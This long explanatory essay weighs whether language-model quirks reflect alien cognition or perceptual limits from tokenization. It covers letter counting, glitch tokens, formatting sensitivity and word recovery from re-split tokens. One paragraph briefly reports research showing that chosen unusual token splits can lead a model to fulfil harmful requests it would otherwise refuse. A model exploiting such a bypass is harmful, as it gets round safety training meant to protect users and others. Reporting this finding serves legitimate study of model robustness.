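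The researchers didn't give the tests to people. They warn that many model behaviors are humanlike in some ways and not in others, so people who ask directly whether a model is like a human will tend to find the answer they wanted. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tested five models from four companies and found the same kinds of effect. It recommends treating language models as "a distinct type of system", which is a weaker claim than that they are alien minds.

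Still, the finding could be a bigger problem than glitch tokens for the claim that models have humanlike values. If a model's answers lean toward what people commonly write, its moral judgements should be most humanlike on questions people have discussed at length and least reliable on new kinds of case, which are the real test of its value concepts. Giving the model the letters of every word wouldn't help with this.

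The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a stronger conclusion in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. One problem about counting kiwis picked over three days, for example, included the detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models tested did substantially worse with the added details. Among people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar tasks, but a language model can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. Mitchell argues from these bizarre and unpredictable errors that whatever internal models of the world such systems have are "not like ours".

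That claim is stronger than the errors support. Schoolchildren also subtract numbers they should ignore, because most problems they get at school use every number given. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, a failure of this kind may reflect an interfering habit rather than a lack of competence. An unhumanlike pattern of errors is good evidence that a model reaches its answers in an unhumanlike way, but finding out whether its concept of a kiwi is also strange would take a different kind of test.

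According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the argument had moved by July 2026 to the intermediate text that reasoning models write. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Other researchers found that strings of dots could work in place of written steps. These findings are better evidence for the alien-cognition view than a miscounted letter, because the text reads like human reasoning while the model may be doing something else.

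Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and he blamed Apple's earlier negative results about reasoning on a training quirk in now-obsolete models. One of OpenAI's reasoning models had by then solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Nobody in the article denies that these systems get hard problems right, but the two sides disagree about how they do it. Both accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest ones.

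### Strange mechanisms in brains and models

Alexander's later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that odd mechanisms are weak evidence of an odd mind. Anthropic researchers studying how Claude predicts where a line of text will break found that it represents positions in the line as points on helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. Neuroscientists have described human navigation in similarly strange terms, with brain cells that track a person's location using high-dimensional doughnut shapes, yet people don't experience these shapes when they find their way around.

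Alexander explains the similarity by distinguishing what shaped a mind from what it thinks about. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, and the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. He compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction. In each case the learning process builds a model of the world on top of peculiar low-level machinery. A person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or the next sensation, and by the same reasoning a model doing a sum needn't be thinking about the next token.

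Alexander wrote this against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, not against Yudkowsky and Soares, and it doesn't contradict his 2022 remark, which was about behavior. His argument shows that a strange mechanism doesn't imply a strange mind. It doesn't explain strange behavior, because the doughnuts in a person's brain normally produce ordinary behavior, such as walking to the kitchen. Alexander also allows that brains and language models use different algorithms and that some of the differences may be important.

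### What would a model trained on alien writing be like?

If extraterrestrials had invented the same kind of neural network and trained it on their own writing, any similarities between their model and ours would probably come from the network and the training method, and any differences would probably come from the data. This thought experiment helps to sort the evidence.

Some traits seem likely to appear in both models. Before chatbot training, both might get stuck repeating a phrase. Both could write a long program in one pass without getting tired or bored, and both would begin each session with no memory of the last. If the aliens' tokenizer also split words into chunks, their model would have trouble with spelling too and would probably have glitch tokens. The preference for likely answers that McCoy and colleagues found should also appear, but the likely answers would be whatever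 the aliens usually write.

The two models would differ in moral judgement. A model trained on English text can predict how a person would respond to a dilemma, while one trained only on the aliens' text would have no information about people. How much else would differ is debatable. One side argues that much of what the two models learned would coincide, because chemistry and logic are the same everywhere. The other side replies that a network learns its algorithms from its data. The same network can generalize well from real labels or memorize random ones without learning anything general, so its design doesn't determine what it will learn.

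On this way of sorting, the tendency to go wrong on a rare token comes from the machine, while the particular reply "You're a jerk" comes from the training data, since a model trained on alien text would presumably have produced an insult in the alien language. Input-level quirks are therefore evidence that language models differ from people, as alien-cognition theorists say. But they are mostly evidence about the part of a model that would be the same whatever it was trained on, and a model's values, if it has any, should depend heavily on its training data.

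A model that knows human morality could still have alien motives. Its knowledge is at first an ability to predict what people would say, and it could predict a fictional alien's moral judgments just as easily. Developers can connect the model's answers to actions, so that its predictions of human judgments guide what it does. Whether they continue to guide it under pressure depends on the machine and its later training as well as on the data.

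### How much should a quirk change anyone's mind?

Evidence favours one view over another only if one view made it more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{alien} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{perceptual} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{alien})}{P(\text{perceptual})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{alien})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{perceptual})}$$

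Suppose someone thinks one of the two views must be right and gives each an even chance. The numbers below are made up to show how the rule works.

| Observation | Chance if the perceptual view is right | Chance if the alien-cognition view is right | Belief in the alien-cognition view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model miscounts letters | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Its verdict on a clear moral case flips when a tab replaces a colon | 10% | 60% | 86% |
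| Its verdict on that case stays the same | 90% | 40% | 31% |

Both views predict that a model that receives tokens will miscount letters, so observing this moves belief by about one percentage point. Ten such quirks would raise it to 63% if they were independent, but they aren't. If one tokenizer causes all ten, the other nine add almost no evidence beyond the first.

It is harder to agree on how likely each view makes a particular reply to a glitch token. Someone who thinks the perceptual view gave no reason to expect "You're a jerk" will see that reply as strong evidence against it, while a defender will say that a system forced to answer an unreadable word might produce anything. Millions of people use chatbots, so somebody will post a bizarre reply whichever view is right, and the existence of that post is much weaker evidence than the rate at which such replies occur.

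At least four observations would be better evidence because the two views predict different results. One is whether the failures come from the input and disappear when it is corrected. If the perceptual view is right, input-level quirks should trace back to tokens and layout, and correcting the input should remove them without leaving equally strange failures elsewhere. An alien-cognition theorist should expect the correction to remove only those quirks, because the same way of thinking will also show up in tasks where the input was fine, as with GPT-4's trouble reversing unlikely sentences.

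The views also differ over what happens to the meaning of an ordinary word when it is split into unusual tokens. On the perceptual view, the model should identify the word, and from then on its hidden states should be much the same as if the word had been tokenized normally. If meaning is tied to the form of the input, the hidden states should stay different, and so should how the model uses them.

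If the perceptual view is right, a model's moral judgements should be stable when formatting changes. A change of layout might tip a borderline judgement, as tiredness might in a person, but it shouldn't alter the verdict on gratuitous cruelty. It also shouldn't affect moral answers more than answers to other questions of similar difficulty. Frequent reversals on clear cases would suggest that the model's verdicts depend on something other than a humanlike grasp of what is wrong.

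The last difference is over whether a model can acquire values from text whose meaning has nothing to do with them. If a model learns from a text's content rather than its form, it should acquire a preference only from content that bears on it. The alien-cognition view allows that a model could pick up a liking or a moral attitude from material that has no relevant meaning for any human reader. People can absorb an attitude from a tone of voice, but not from a list of random numbers.

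## How far tokenization and formatting cause the failures blamed on them

If the perceptual view is right, models should do worst on letter tasks where tokens hide the most, and they should improve when given the individual letters. Both predictions are partly true. Tokenization makes spelling harder to learn, but models also miscount things that tokenization doesn't hide, and models that read text byte by byte still do badly on many spelling tasks. The perceptual view explains glitch tokens much better. The measured effect of layout depends a good deal on how researchers score the answers.

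### Do tokens predict which letter questions go wrong?

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested seven models released in 2023 and 2024 on strings of four to ten characters. They told the models to reply with only a number, so a model couldn't spell the word out first.

| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does this letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
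| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The strawberry question is therefore the easiest of the four. Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word correlated with wrong answers. When GPT-4o counted a letter, its accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (0.01) and correlated weakly with the word's length (−0.10). The strongest correlation was with the true count (−0.34), so the model tended to make more mistakes when the letter appeared more times in the word.

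This pattern may be weaker evidence against the perceptual view than it seems, because a model that couldn't detect the letters at all might also produce it. If the model always guessed a small number, it would usually be right about words with one r and wrong about words with four. Models in the study did tend to undercount. It's also hard to measure how much tokenization hurts performance by comparing words that a tokenizer has already split, since the letters are missing from the input in every case.

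Questions about position gave clearer results. Identifying the last n in "cinnamon" as the eighth letter requires information about how many letters each token contains and where the n falls inside its own token. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with correlations of about −0.25, and no other property that Uzan and Pinter measured predicted its errors as well. The perceptual view predicts this pattern, but the effect is modest.

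*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) made a better-controlled comparison by pairing English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings rarely contain the letter sequences that a tokenizer has learned to merge into single tokens, so their tokens averaged 1.9 characters, against 3.2 for English. Models should do better on the English words if they rely on familiarity, and on the random strings if long tokens hamper them. The difference was not significant in 172 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. Long tokens therefore probably do some harm, but on most of these tasks the harm was too small to detect.

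Larni and colleagues also report that when models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy at giving the length of an English word fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. They attribute the fall to tokenization. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to measure however they are tokenized. The same problem affects their finding that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, because those random strings would tend to be shorter.

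### Counting when nothing is hidden

A model might fail to count letters because it is bad at counting. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026) tested models' counting by planting visible items in a passage and asking how many there were. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of 12 groups of models answering without reasoning was 100% for three items, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

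Reasoning first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passage lengths. A model that works through the items one at a time can still slip at each step. If it slips with probability $\gamma$, and the slips are independent, its chance of counting $N$ items correctly is about

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

With a 2% chance of a slip, the model would be right 94% of the time for three items and 67% for twenty.

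Models that must answer immediately are therefore bad at counting in general. But these models could count to three, so that weakness doesn't explain the most famous error, miscounting the three r's in "strawberry". This suggests that letters pose a problem of their own.

That problem may arise later in the model than the perceptual view implies. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) 10,000 letter-counting questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The models scored close to 33%, no better than guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1".

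Datta and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the count from the models' hidden states, and tested it on words that it had not met in training. It could recover the count from early and middle layers, so some information about the letters had got in. To find out what happened to it, they used a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on an altered prompt, such as one about "ada", replaced a single hidden state with the saved one, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the original answer:

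$$P_{\text{restored}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of the original prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two most likely wrong answers. A negative result means the patched component works against the correct answer. Datta and colleagues found such components mainly in the last two layers and concluded that the models often work out the correct count and then suppress it.

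That conclusion is a little too strong. A classifier trained on a thousand words for each possible count may extract information that the model never learned to use. The patching test also required prompts on which the model already favored the right count, so it is weaker evidence about the questions the model got wrong. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that these models miscounted simply because they had no access to the letters.

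*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (May 2026) found something similar when models were counting items in a list. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, depending on the model. In three of the six models, a readout of the hidden states gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer did. Tokenization didn't hide anything about these items, so models can lose track of a count between the hidden states and the answer even when tokenization isn't involved.

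### Giving a model its letters

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, trained two models of about 800 million parameters that read the same data in the same order and differed only in how they received text. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, each token's vector also carried its spelling:

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \tilde{e}_{b_i}\Big)$$

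The first term is the usual embedding of token $t$. The sum adds a vector for each of the token's first 16 bytes (roughly its letters), adjusted to mark the byte's position, and $\alpha$ keeps the two parts at a similar scale.

| Task | Ordinary model | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

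Supplying the letters more than doubled counting accuracy, which is good causal evidence that tokenization contributes to the failure. But the improved model got nearly three in four questions wrong. When asked for "wheat" backwards, models with and without the letters wrote it forwards. Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word takes a procedure the models had not learned, and knowing the letters doesn't supply it. These models were very small by current standards, so the size of the benefit might differ in a large one.

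Experiments by Cosma and colleagues show how a tokenizer slows learning. They invented words out of random letters, so that a model could not use meaning or grammar as a clue, and trained models of about 10 million parameters to edit them. Twelve of the 19 tasks required knowledge of the letters, such as deleting every r or reversing each word, and none involved counting. Models with larger vocabularies learned to work with letters later. This makes sense, because a model has to learn the spelling of each token separately and sees each one less often when there are more of them. When the researchers added a small module that gives the model information about the letters in each token, the models learned this early and vocabulary size made little difference.

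Some models that read raw bytes do worse on spelling tasks than a model of similar size that reads ordinary tokens, although the evidence above suggests they should be good at spelling. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, compared several byte-level models on two collections of spelling and letter-editing tasks. Three earlier byte-level models averaged between 47% and 49%, while Olmo 3, the token-based model, averaged 56%.

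This result is awkward for the perceptual view. GPT-3's failure to rhyme could be excused because help came too late, but the byte-level models received every letter from the start of training and still got about half the tasks wrong. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its tokenizer by training on much more text. If so, practice with spelling can matter more than access to letters. Models get little of that practice from ordinary writing, which rarely spells words out.

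Bolmo, which Minixhofer and colleagues built by converting Olmo 3 to read bytes, scored 75%. They also trained it on 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, so the conversion alone doesn't explain the score. But Bolmo still did better than the ordinary Olmo 3 when both had the same additional training data. Access to letters seems to help most when a model is also trained on tasks that require them.

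### How well newer models do

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, tested more than 30 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%, while native speakers averaged 89.2%. Zhao and colleagues see the gap as support for "tokenizer blindness", but several of their tasks have little to do with hidden letters. In one, the model has to reorder a list of words so that no two neighbouring words stay next to each other. People scored 93% and o3 scored 32%, although the task needs no spelling. Another task uses a character drawn as a grid of ones and zeros, which people can simply look at. On counting how often a word or character occurs in a passage, o3 scored higher than people, 96% to 89%.

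The gap also depends heavily on language. In English, o3 scored 86.7% and people 91.5%, but in Korean o3 scored 67.8% and people 91.7%. (Zhao and colleagues don't explain why o3 averages 74.6% overall in their figures by language but 65.6% in their figures by task.) Tokenizers designed mainly for alphabets may partly explain the larger gap in Korean, but models also see much less Korean text in training.

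By October 2026, open models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90% or more on Larni and colleagues' simpler tasks when given four worked examples. These tasks were giving the length of a string, checking whether it contained a letter, spotting palindromes and choosing the longest of several strings. Larger models did better. Without reasoning first, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the right length 70%, 88% and 96% of the time.

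Harder tasks separated the models more. GPT-OSS-20B scored 89% at finding the smallest number of single-letter edits that turn one string into another, and no other model scored above 43%. When the models had to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, a task a person would need to do slowly and carefully, the best score was 6.75%.

Working in steps usually helps with letters, but there are exceptions:

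| Source and date | Model and task | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5, all ten tasks | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | o1-mini, all ten tasks | 24.6% | 37.3% |
| Larni and colleagues, October 2026 | Open models, length of English words of six or more tokens | 46.2% | 75% |
| Larni and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B, palindromes | 95.2% | 88.6% |

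The third row may overstate or understate what reasoning adds, because its two figures come from partly different sets of models. The last row compares a single model with and without reasoning, and reasoning made its performance worse.

None of these scores comes from the strongest systems of late 2026, which would probably do better. But small variations in the question can still make stronger models fail. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to get wrong answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example by misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r. They also found signs that developers had trained newer models on the original question. Any model with access to code can avoid the problem altogether by running a single line.

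### How a glitch token comes about

The perceptual explanation is much more complete for glitch tokens. Developers build a tokenizer from one sample of text and train the model on another. The glitch token SolidGoldMagikarp was the username of someone who posted very often in a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The usual explanation is that the tokenizer's sample contained many of these posts, so byte-pair encoding made the name a single token, but the model's training text contained hardly any.

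A token can be missing from the training data even without a mismatch of this kind. In the toy vocabulary built from "set new new renew reset renew", three of the six tokens added by merging (ne, new and ␣r) no longer occur in the sample after the sixth merge, because later merges have absorbed every instance. They keep their numbers and their rows in the embedding table, but a model trained on that sample would get no examples of them. "StreamerBot" was probably a leftover of this sort, since the same vocabulary contained the longer "TPPStreamerBot".

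Training changes a token's input vector when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the model learns nothing about what it means. On the output side, training does have an effect, but only a negative one. Each time the model predicts the next token, training adjusts the output vector $e_k$ of every token $k$ in the vocabulary:

$$e_k \leftarrow e_k - \eta\,\big(y_k - \mathbb{1}[k \text{ is correct}]\big)\,h_N$$

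Here $y_k$ is the probability the model gave token $k$, $h_N$ is the final hidden state and $\eta$ is a small step size. The bracket is negative for the correct token, which moves its vector toward the hidden state and raises its score next time. The bracket is positive for every other token, which moves its vector away and lowers its score, so training only ever pushes away a token that is never correct.

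When someone asked GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model could hardly have succeeded, because it received a vector that training had given no meaning, and it had learned never to produce the one token that would have been correct. Without the leading space, the same letters split into several ordinary tokens, and OpenAI's later tokenizers also split the name that way.

The 2024 survey *Fishing for Magikarp* used this explanation to predict which tokens a model would be unable to repeat. It searched for tokens whose vectors looked untrained, asked each model to repeat them, and found tokens that failed the test in a wide range of models. Being able to predict these failures from the vectors is strong evidence that the explanation is right.

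Tokenization doesn't explain why GPT-3 answered with an insult instead of saying that it didn't understand. Human writing contains many examples of people mishearing each other, but none of a reader receiving a meaningless vector mid-sentence, so GPT-3 may have had no way to recognize its situation.

### Why a model might rank 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024, users discovered that several chatbots ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The models received both numbers in full and compared them wrongly. Tokenization may have contributed, since many tokenizers turn the "11" into a single token that looks like the whole number eleven.

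Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, examined why a small Llama model judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Some of the neurons active during the comparison were associated with the attacks of 11 September, and others with Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, just as 11 September comes after 8 September. When Transluce suppressed such neurons, the model could give the right answer. The model seems to have recognized the numbers but treated them as dates or verse numbers instead of decimals.

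A miscount of letters can have a similar cause. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founding letter of the laboratory Transluce, asked a Llama model how many "rs" are in "berry", and it answered zero. Transluce's tool showed activity in neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. This was a single trial, and the commenter doesn't mention testing whether suppressing unrelated neurons had the same effect, so the correct answer may have been luck.

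These cases count against the perceptual view's explanation of the errors, but they give little support to the alien-cognition view. Schoolchildren learning decimals often make the same mistake with 9.11, because they treat the digits after the point as a whole number. A person could also misread "Rs". If the model's concepts interfered with its arithmetic here, they were at least recognizably human concepts.

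### How much does layout change right answers?

Tokenization itself causes some sensitivity to layout. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* gives the example of a prompt that ends with a space. Because no word follows, the space becomes its own token. With the paper's toy vocabulary, a model's training data would have contained "␣new" as one token and never a lone space, so a prompt ending in a space would be unfamiliar to the model. The paper's remedy is to convert the model's token probabilities into character probabilities, so it no longer matters where a token ends.

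Most layout effects don't have such a simple explanation. In 2023, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats that mean the same thing to a reader. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the model having the knowledge being tested, since that knowledge shouldn't depend on punctuation.

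In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variation comes from the scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. A common way to score multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and checks which option it gives the highest probability. If a template leads the model to begin its reply with "The answer is", the options may all have tiny probabilities at that point, so the highest may mean very little.

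Scored this way, Gemma-2, a small Google model, got between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answer and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the correct one. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (They also report a range of 17 points after rescoring, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points.) Rankings of the four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

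The scoring method evidently failed to detect scientific knowledge that Gemma-2 already had. This is a clear example of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, although here the auxiliary factor was in the test, not the model. But the result doesn't show that scoring causes every layout effect. Hua and colleagues didn't vary the character between worked examples, the change that made GPT-4o's score collapse in Su and colleagues' tests. And on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, the correlation between rankings of the four open models reached only 0.50 even with the better scoring.

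To check the judge, they had human annotators mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The share of questions affected was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 14% on the school science questions.

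An average can therefore stay about the same while individual answers change, because as many become right as become wrong. The changes were most common on the hardest test, which suggests that layout mostly changes answers in which the model had low confidence. But 14% is still a lot for questions on which Gemma-2 scored 90%.

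## How models recover words from unusual tokens, and what is lost

The perceptual view predicts that a model's early layers identify a word however it is split, so the later layers work on the same meaning as usual. Researchers have tested this by splitting words in ways that did not occur in training. Some models rebuild most of the words within a few layers and answer questions almost as well as before, but at least one does no better than guessing. Even with ordinary tokenization, models rate two words as more alike in meaning when the words happen to share a token.

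### Answering questions from re-split text

Zheng and colleagues re-split whole test questions into tokens that differed from the canonical tokenization. In one version, they broke tokens into smaller pieces from the vocabulary, choosing at random among all the finer splits of the text. In the other, they used one token per letter. They didn't change the text or give the models extra training.

| Model | Random splits | Letter by letter |
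|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

*Share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over 20 tests.*

The paper's abstract gives only Qwen's figures, which are the best of the three models'. The percentages also overstate how much ability the models kept, because guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it received the text as individual letters. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing among four options would score about 25%, so it kept only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

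On a few tasks, unusual splits immediately improved Llama-3.1's accuracy, even though the model had never trained on them. When it received single characters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at saying what a piece of code does. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of the left. The model's own tokenizer splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, which makes it awkward to line up two numbers for addition.

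Re-splitting a word still affects how models read it, because they mistake re-split words for misspellings. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with chatbot training and one without, could repeat a re-split word correctly more than 90% of the time. But when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split unusually, they scored 56% and 48%, about the same as guessing.

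This explains an odd result with models that had no chatbot training. When Zheng and colleagues gave one of them a recipe request tokenized letter by letter, its answer began "I aam glade tio hear". Such a model continues whatever text it receives, so it probably imitated what looked like spelling mistakes in the request. A chatbot writes its reply as a separate turn, so the reply need not match the user's spelling. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training a small model to answer requests with and without a template separating the two turns. Without the template, the share of common English words in its replies fell from 79% to 7%.

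A model can therefore recover the meaning of a re-split word while wrongly inferring that the writer can't spell. People also draw conclusions from typos, but here the text contains no typos. Even if the later layers have the right words, their input can't be exactly the same as usual.

Safety training may carry over to unusual token splits less well than meaning does. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that a user can choose splits that lead a model to give unsafe answers. A model has to understand a harmful request to fulfil it, so in those cases the model still understood the request but no longer refused it. As with the disguised requests of 2022, late training may have taught the model to refuse only certain forms of request.

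### Looking for the word inside the model

Test scores can't reveal whether a model rebuilds words or works directly from their letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the words in the hidden states of three models. They gave each model a question letter by letter. At every layer, they compared each letter's hidden state with all the vectors in the model's embedding table and listed the five tokens that matched best. A token counts as recovered if it appears in any of these lists. The word recovery score of layer $\ell$ is the share of the text's normal tokens that the model has recovered there:

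$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the canonical tokenization, and $P^{(\ell)}$ is the set of tokens on any of the top-five lists at layer $\ell$.

For example, the question "What is natural gas?" normally consists of five tokens: What, ␣is, ␣natural, ␣gas and the question mark. If the lists at the third layer include all of these except ␣natural, the score is 4/5, or 80%. If ␣natural appears on a list two layers later, perhaps at its final l, the score rises to 100%. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because the question mark is a token in either version and a long question gives tokens many chances to appear by accident. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a token only if it appeared at its own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern was the same.

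| Model | Points lost with letters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.5 to 7.8 | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 to 9.1 | 51% to 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8 to 35.8 | 56% to 71% |

*Ranges over four question-answering tests.*

Gemma behaves almost exactly as the perceptual view predicts. It recovers nearly every word in its early layers and then answers almost as well as usual. Qwen's performance drops about as little, but it recovers only half of the tokens, and only 39% of those with five or more characters, which include most of the words that carry a question's meaning. Either Qwen can manage without rebuilding these words, or it rebuilds them in a form that the score doesn't measure. The second explanation is plausible because a word is counted as recovered only if a hidden state resembles the token's input vector, and a model could represent the meaning of "natural"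 without that resemblance.

Earlier work suggested that models keep an "inner lexicon" of words that don't match their tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues analysed how models merge the pieces of normally tokenized words into whole-word concepts, and Feucht and colleagues looked for implicit vocabulary items in how models erase information about individual tokens.

### Does the model use the words it recovers?

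A recovered word might be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To find out, Yang and colleagues removed the words from the hidden states and checked whether the models still answered correctly. Each token $t$ has an output vector $w_t$, which they treated as the direction that stands for that token. At each letter of the word, they subtracted the part of the hidden state $h$ that points in this direction:

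$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

If $w_t$ has length one, this removes exactly that part of the hidden state. They repeated the subtraction at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last layer.

All three models did much worse when the removal started in the early layers, and hardly worse when it started in the late ones. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in the early layers, but removing those hurt its performance a lot. It recovered most of the others in later layers, where removing them made little difference. The models seem to use the recovered words early and then work from what they have built out of them.

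In this experiment, a removal that starts earlier also covers more layers, so some of the extra damage may come from the amount of interference. Removing the directions of unrelated words in the same way would have been a useful check.

The second experiment is more convincing because its effect was so specific. A letter can contribute to a word only if attention passes its information to the word's other letters. Yang and colleagues blocked only the attention between letters of the same token. Blocking it from the early layers onward greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it only in later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models.

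They also tried this on a single word, "France". A model that received "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. When they blocked the letters of "France" from exchanging information, "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The model still answered with capitals, but it could no longer reliably identify the country.

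### How far the result generalizes

Larger models recover words better than smaller ones in the same family. On ARC-Easy, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points when they received text as individual letters. Gemma lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion. This gives some reason to expect that today's much larger models handle such text well.

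Size doesn't explain the differences between families, however. Mistral-7B fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about chance level, while Qwen-7B lost only 2.3 points on the same test. Yet the two models' recovery scores developed similarly across the layers. Yang and colleagues examined two features of the models' design, but neither explained the difference.

These results rule out the general claim that language models rebuild words from any tokens and then carry on as normal. They are weaker evidence against the perceptual view itself. Llama-3.2-3B may be like a reader who can't make out someone's handwriting, which is a clear failure of perception. It would be stronger evidence against the view if a model recovered a word and then used it differently from the same word in its usual form. Mistral may be an example, since it recovered about as many words as Qwen and still couldn't answer. But the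 recovery score leaves out much of what Qwen does to succeed, so Mistral may be failing at something the score doesn't measure.

### How Claude tracks the length of a line

Models can also recover properties of text that their tokens don't show at all. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. This study found the helices mentioned in Alexander's argument about strange mechanisms. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but Claude receives only token numbers, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how many fit, and how long the next word is. For widths from 15 to 150 characters, it usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

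Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation through the model. A token's embedding vector already encodes the token's length in characters. In the first two layers, several attention heads (units that each perform attention separately) together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. This early estimate is typically off by about five characters. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and then corrects it if the tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads compare the combined estimate with the line width, and later layers check whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

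To check that Claude uses this internal count, the researchers replaced it with other values on a line that had reached 42 characters, and this changed whether Claude broke the line. When they deleted the count, Claude's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

Claude can therefore learn about characters it never receives if this helps often enough in predicting its training text. Line breaks occur throughout old emails, court rulings and computer code, but people rarely write down how many r's a word has. This supports Cosma and colleagues' suggestion that models learn facts about characters in much the same way as other knowledge.

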